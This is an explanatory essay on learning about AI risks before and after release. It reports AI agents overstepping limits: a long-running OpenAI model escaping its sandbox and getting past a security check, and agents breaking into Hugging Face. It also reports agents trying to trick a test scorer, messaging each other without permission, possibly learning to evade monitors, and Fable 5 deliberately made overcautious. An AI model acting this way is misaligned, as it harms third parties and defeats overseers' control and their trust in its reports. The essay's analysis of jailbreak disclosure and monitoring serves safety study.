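People can also disagree about whether the average itself has jumped. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding as ability increasing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and saw a substantial jump with the Mythos models, followed by a moderately faster rise. METR had rejected the idea of a jump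 alone, but its data also fit a jump followed by a faster rise well.

Outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether the steps are small. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but without the evidence the public cannot check how large the latest steps were.

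### Holding a model back

When a company withholds a model, its next release is a larger step for the public. If each new model doubles the time horizon, withholding one and releasing its successor gives the public a fourfold increase at once, and withholding two makes the increase eightfold. The public also loses the chance to discover problems with the withheld models. The effect is smaller if other companies release similar models in the meantime, since people can learn from those.

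A larger step may still be safer if the company uses the extra time to test the model properly. Two smaller releases without proper testing could be more dangerous than one larger release after six months of testing, especially if the models have abilities that are dangerous the first time someone uses them.

Delaying training has a different effect from delaying release. If a company trains a model later, its own staff have to wait too. If it finishes the model and keeps it, staff can use it while everyone else falls behind, which is the gap that AI Futures Notes warns about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general releases, while *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports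 that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks.

### Why danger may not wait for release

Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that advanced AI could be dangerous before release because it could gain influence outside the place where its developers are testing it. A car with faulty brakes, by contrast, endangers few people while it is still in the factory. An AI connected to the internet might copy itself or get into other systems, and one without a connection might manipulate the people working on it. Safety checks required only before release would come too late to prevent this.

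METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, sets out three ways an unreleased model could cause serious harm:

- **Theft:** a criminal or a government steals the model's weights and uses it without safeguards.
- **Internal misuse:** employees use the model for a harmful purpose of their own.
- **The model's own actions:** the model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

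Theft of a model's weights is especially hard to undo. A company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but METR points out that the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is using them. Once a thief has a copy, the result resembles an open-weights release, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

Staged release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but gives little protection against theft or against the model acting against its developer's wishes. The chance of theft depends on the company's security and on how much somebody wants the model. The chance that the model acts against its developer's wishes depends on how many copies are running, for how long, and what they can access. A company with a few hundred researchers can run thousands of copies internally.

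METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, such as people using a public model for cybercrime, but complains that companies rely too heavily on the release date. It wants them to forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building one they can't handle safely, and test each model for dangerous abilities before many staff use it. It also wants companies to secure a model's weights before developing a stronger one, and to tell the public what precautions they are taking.

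When METR published this argument, it was largely a prediction about stronger models. By July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thought those models had arrived. Axios quotes him as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Two episodes at OpenAI that summer give his claim some support.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff began to use it under monitoring.

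Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The new model often kept trying to get around those limits. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not detected this behavior. The model's persistence made it good at difficult mathematics and more likely to find weaknesses in its surroundings.

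In one case, staff had the model take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a substantial improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to do so.

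In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the check and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

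- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which it had been doing less well than in short ones.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it until a user has looked at what the model is doing.
- It made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. For example, the model explored some of its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

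### Whether this supports iterative deployment

OpenAI cites the episode as evidence for iterative deployment, because "deployment reveals behaviors" that tests miss. This reading is reasonable if deployment includes use by a company's own staff. Real work exposed failures that the existing tests had not, and the company improved both the model and the tests before giving more people access.

The episode is much weaker evidence for public release. OpenAI's staff discovered the failures, and monitoring helped because the company could see what the model was doing and pause it. Public users would have run far more sessions, but fewer would have had the expertise to recognise the problem. If anything, the episode shows that a company can learn a lot from real use before it releases a model.

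It also weakens the assumption that lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI had built its controls around models that took a few actions and stopped when blocked. The new model's developers had deliberately trained it to work for longer, and its persistence made those controls inadequate. They could have foreseen that it would need different safeguards, even if they could not have predicted each failure.

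The posting on GitHub also had a lasting effect. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI lost only a private research result, and the contest may have benefited. But if the model had posted instructions for a weapon, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

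### The attack on Hugging Face

The second episode had much more serious consequences. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR's inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a larger group of about 1,200 that had been exchanging messages without permission. Investigators attributed most of the activity to a "highly persistent" internal model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already begun to release. They found little sign that the agents aimed to deceive people. Most were trying to pass a test, and many aimed to trick its automatic scorer.

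Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of the full report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). The company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' sessions and did not pay them, but it limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour and mainly to the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

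Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, discovered the intrusion. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI says its security team had also noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

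The damage was limited partly because the agents were mostly looking for information about a test. Agents with the same skills and a more destructive aim would have had much the same opportunity. The attack is therefore evidence for METR's third route to harm, a model's own actions before release, though it fell far short of catastrophe.

The way OpenAI ran the test also made it more dangerous than ordinary use in one respect. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. Testers have good reason to do this, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about how well it could. But it means that a model may be least restrained during a test of a dangerous ability. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, so a member of the public using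 GPT-5.6 Sol would have faced protections that the agents in the test did not.

OpenAI published its reassuring account of the long-running model only a day before it admitted responsibility for the attack. Whether or not the same model was involved, the company had learned from a failure with persistent models in one part of its research but had not applied the lesson everywhere it ran them.

### California's lawsuit

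On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of endangering and misleading the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, the state wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

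*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case concerned something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled, but neither position supports the argument for learning by experience. If the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI could have learned the lesson without it, and no major laboratory can assume that an unreleased model is safely contained if they all have the same problem.

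The state also alleges that OpenAI told its investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on one person's mistake warning others. If the allegations are true, OpenAI may have learned from its errors while other developers, who could have made the same ones, did not.

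### Whether a waiting period helps

In response to risks like these, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes limits on how soon a company may use a new model to build better ones. These "speed limits" are one of its five principles for AI legislation. Amodei wants them to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, the successor builds another, and people neither intervene nor understand what is happening.

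Anthropic has adopted a short delay as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before it, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend this substantially.

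Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, he reasons, six such waits would postpone the disaster by only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes its work could destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei responds to this general view in his essay, where he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

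Fourteen days is about an eighth of the doubling time in METR's time-horizon trend, so the wait alone will do little to slow progress. Its value depends on what the company discovers in that time. Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview before internal use took only 24 hours, so two weeks would allow a much longer check. But it took users about a month to find the prompt that improved GPT-3's reasoning, and OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

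The wait would not have prevented that attack, which happened during a test. Anthropic's promise only postpones the use of a new model for research on making future models more capable, so staff can still test the model and use it for other work during the wait. Thieves can also steal its weights on the first day.

Delaying training goes further, because a model that does not exist cannot escape or be stolen. Amodei said Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. This is close to what METR recommended in 2025, though six weeks may not be enough to solve either problem.

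Other proposals would help outsiders learn from what happens inside companies. Amodei supports placing evaluators within a company and giving them much the same access as its employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some evaluators in this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record every incident in which their agents misbehave and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Such arrangements could spread a warning from one company to the rest, but they too would work only if someone survived the first incident and understood it.

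These measures mostly move a model's first use inside the company. That helps when the main danger is a malicious user, because a company can choose its staff, watch the model closely and stop it quickly. It also worked reasonably well for OpenAI's long-running model. But if the danger is that the model itself will break out, the first internal test is already risky. The developer has to build a sandbox that can hold the model before knowing what the model can do, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that this is hard when the model is much smarter than the people building it.

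## Whether harm is noticed and a release undone in time

If a sandbox fails, or somebody finds a harmful use for a public model that nobody had tested for, the damage depends on how quickly the developer can correct the problem. After the first harmful use, somebody has to notice it, the developer has to learn of it and act, and the action has to work.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening in time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. The delays also add up. Suppose a company takes three weeks to notice that someone has stolen its data, and investigators take another week to trace the attack to an AI model. The developer then spends two days deciding what to do and three building a filter. The problem has lasted 33 days, and the developer controlled only the last five, so it would gain far more from learning of the theft sooner than from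 working faster afterwards.

### Who sees the dangerous abilities

Developers put their strongest safeguards on the abilities they fear most, so ordinary users rarely see those abilities. When a biologist asks Fable 5 a sensitive question, the system passes it to a weaker model, and the biologist learns only what the weaker model can do. A year of public use without reported harm would be good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work against ordinary users, but it would provide little evidence about how much the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

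The loss is usually worth accepting, because the developer can study the unprotected model internally and with vetted partners. But the loss weakens the case for releasing models publicly to discover dangerous abilities.

People who get past the safeguards include researchers who want to report the weakness and others who want the harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. These reports are clearer evidence of what such groups want from AI models than of what they have got from them. A group like this will not tell the developer what it finds.

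### Searching the traffic for misuse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse without waiting for complaints. Usually, small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers as they arrive and block those that look dangerous, and other programs later search stored conversations for suspicious patterns. Staff review what these searches find.

The main difficulty is that dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a day's 100 million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, the company needs more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, and each will go days between real cases. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*,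 warn that people who see too many false alarms come to treat every alarm as false. They suggest grading alarms by seriousness and responding to weak evidence only with mild measures, such as filtering an answer.

A classifier also needs a description of what to catch. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, is meant to find patterns that nobody has thought to describe. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then sorts the groups into broader categories that staff can browse. In a test on artificial conversations whose subjects Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

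Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for manipulating search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time had no violation to flag. Clio also showed that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it.

This is discovery from public use, and it does not depend on anyone complaining. But to protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few users or conversations. It is therefore good at finding things that many people do, such as sending spam or seeking medical advice, but likely to miss a single catastrophic conversation.

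Attackers can also spread their work over many requests, as the spies who used Claude Code did. A developer has to keep records to connect those requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic said this would help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over several requests, and that it would not train models on the data. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the policy overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing.

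Customers with confidential data lose some privacy under this policy, and patient attackers may still evade it. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can space suspicious actions so far apart that defenders fail to connect them. If someone took one step every five weeks, a 30-day record would never contain two of the steps, unless Anthropic had already flagged the account.

None of this works for an open-weights model that people run on their own computers, because the developer receives no traffic to search. A cloud company that rents out computers might notice something, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using such companies as an additional check, but this wouldn't cover people who own their hardware.

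### Getting a warning to the developer

Outsiders who discover a problem often struggle to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any formal route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it was fixed. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but these agreements left it unclear whether a researcher could warn the other companies.

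Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement of their report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

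xAI did not answer the researcher's one email, so the researcher could not tell whether the company had done anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, since a written record of a danger could help a victim prove negligence. They also complain that companies grade the reports themselves and gain from calling them minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in wider access for testers. He also has better contacts than most, but says companies still dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and do not guarantee a fix.

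Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish the findings after a fix. Software security has had such a body since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that body. The tool will help only if AI companies respond.

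### Corrections short of withdrawal

Once a developer knows about a problem, it has more options than leaving the model alone or switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues group them into five kinds:

- **Users:** block particular people, or limit the model to an approved list.
- **Frequency:** cap how many requests people can send or how many actions the model can take in a given time.
- **Features:** filter answers, shorten the model's memory or limit how much it can do by itself.
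- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using certain tools.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, cut the power to it or destroy it.

Containing an incident means stopping it from spreading, which is different from fixing its cause. If a user is designing a dangerous virus with a model's help, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account. If the user has already circulated the design, closing the account won't stop it from spreading, but the developer can still prevent other users from getting the same help.

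Because containment can come too late, O'Brien and colleagues think some corrections should be automatic. For example, a filter that detects instructions for a new pathogen should block them without waiting for a manager, because sending the answer may be enough to cause the harm. For less clear cases, they suggest giving several people the authority to stop a model, as Toyota lets any worker stop a production line. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety rules sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

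Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers had built anything on either. A hospital or power company that relies on a model may suffer if it is withdrawn suddenly, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with such customers in advance on a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. Without a fallback, a company that discovers a danger will have a legitimate reason to delay withdrawing the model.

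### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a leading model that was already in public use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against hacking in the month before launch. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. They found none in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models and did not find one either.

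Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. Within three days, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. InfoQ (2026) says that Amazon's security team took the matter to the White House.

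On Friday 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

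Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Amazon's researchers had therefore found a gap in the safeguards, but not a new ability.

Anthropic had also expected some gaps in this area. It had deliberately made Fable 5 overcautious, more so than any earlier model, so a jailbreak that got slightly past the classifiers would usually unlock something harmless. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers' technique had unlocked only harmless, routine defensive work.

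The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic had an interest in concluding the problem was minor. But it named the models that could do the same things, so others can check this. The government's decision to lift the controls also fits its account. Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

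The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide very quickly, but weaker evidence that people will withdraw the right model for the right reason. Attackers could have got the same results from several models that stayed available, while Fable 5's legitimate users lost everything else it could do. Officials may still have had good reason to act before anyone had compared the models, since a more serious jailbreak might have looked much the same on the first day.

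Amazon's researchers found a gap within three days that thousands of hours of testing had not prevented, and defenders of public release could cite this in its favour. However, the earlier testers had been looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, and by 30 June nobody had found one. Amazon's researchers were also professionals at a company whose cloud division belonged to Project Glasswing, so Anthropic could have asked them to look before launch.

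### How serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
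- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The four scores together give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they cannot reduce it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

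Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. A model that finds it today gives attackers nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would score at or near the bottom of the scale.

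A score like this could prevent another worldwide suspension over a minor gap. But it measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, not how much harm they can do. If an open-weights model can already help with a devastating attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a closed model would score close to zero, even though the attack is just as dangerous. Nobody can score a jailbreak until they know what it unlocks, and an attacker may learn that before the developer does.

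For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so even this response may begin after the first harm. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security specialists use for software flaws.

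### Models that nobody can recall

If Fable 5 had been an open-weights model, neither the export controls nor the new classifier could have affected the copies people downloaded in the first three days. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because developers cannot enforce its restrictions on them.

Open models also limit what withdrawing a closed one can achieve. While Fable 5 was suspended, an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a series that the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes with open weights, so no government could have recalled every copy.

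By late 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed models. People have roughly that long to learn about a dangerous ability while someone can still withdraw it. With an eight-month gap, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in April would reach an open one in December. As with Glasswing's head start, the time would help more against hacking than against biological weapons.

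The gap also lets developers of open models learn from other companies' experience. If users or testers discover a danger in a closed model in June, a company planning an open release in December can test for it first. This is one of the better arguments for releasing closed models before open ones. But the second company has to hear about the danger, take it seriously and be willing to withhold its model. A competitor in another country may have little reason to hold back.

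### What the law requires after release

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to the police or another suitable authority when lives are in immediate danger.

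| Rule | What has happened | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
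| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

These periods begin when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. If criminals secretly use a model for two months before the company finds out, the company can meet every deadline and the authorities will still hear two months late. The deadlines also apply only to reporting, so a company can meet them without having repaired anything.

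Both sets of rules mostly define an incident by harm that has already happened, though SB 53 also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. So if a company discovers that its model could help make a weapon and no one has yet used it for that, the company generally has no incident to report under these deadlines.

If an ability is dangerous on first use, even a report within 24 hours comes too late to prevent the first disaster, but it could help prevent a second. If one model had helped someone start an epidemic, other developers would want to know the same day so they could check their own models.

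Duties that apply before any harm occurs are more useful here. The EU code calls for companies to keep gathering evidence about a model after release, including from users and independent researchers, and to update their risk assessments when that evidence undermines them. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At the pace METR measured in November, models improve considerably between summaries.

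Complying with these rules may also fall well short of safety. METR (2025) published a template for companies' safety policies, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### Repairing only what people have seen

Some AI safety researchers argue that a correction may not remove the problem, because developers tend to fix the failures they have seen and leave the cause in place. The reported failures then stop, which looks like progress, while the ones nobody has noticed continue. If the model has learned to avoid whatever its developer detects, later failures will also be harder to see.

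Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times a day and a monitor catches 900 of these cases. The developer trains the model not to do what the monitor caught, and the monitor then catches only nine cases a day. The developer can't tell from this count whether the training removed the cause of the misbehaviour or only taught the model to evade the monitor. In the first case, hidden misbehaviour should have fallen in the same proportion, from 100 cases to one, but in the second, all 100 may remain.

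Commercial pressure makes a less thorough repair attractive even to developers acting in good faith, because it is quicker and customers see the same improvement. Such developers may also tolerate a growing amount of misbehaviour from a model as long as it does enough useful work.

The objection applies less to misuse than to a model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a narrow repair that targeted one reported technique and did not change the model's abilities. But Anthropic wants the model to keep most of those abilities, and has other safeguards for jailbreaks that the classifier misses. Attackers may find another way past the safeguards, but the repair does not train the model to hide misbehaviour from its developer.

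One reply is that developers will get many warnings. Models improve in steps, so a tendency to pursue hidden goals should cause small failures long before it could cause a disaster. Companies also run many copies of a model. If each of 10,000 copies had a 0.1% chance of revealing such a goal, independently of the others, the chance that none would reveal it is about 0.005%. However, copies of one model behave similarly, so a situation in which one doesn't reveal the goal may be one in which none do. Defenders of this view also accept that people might see a series of growing failures and still not fix the cause.

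A better reply is that developers can check whether a repair reached the cause. They can keep some tests and monitors out of training and use them only to measure the result. In the example above, a second monitor that works differently from the first might catch half of the cases the first one misses. If the repair was thorough, the second monitor should find almost none after training. If it still finds about 50 a day, the developer knows that the model has learned to avoid only the first monitor.

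OpenAI checked its long-running model by rerunning tasks in which the model had already misbehaved. This is less demanding than testing it in situations its developers have never used for training, and a good result is more convincing when the model behaves well in both. Even then, the check reveals only failures that the second monitor can recognise. Developers will also be tempted to train on the failures it finds, and each time they do, they need a new check.
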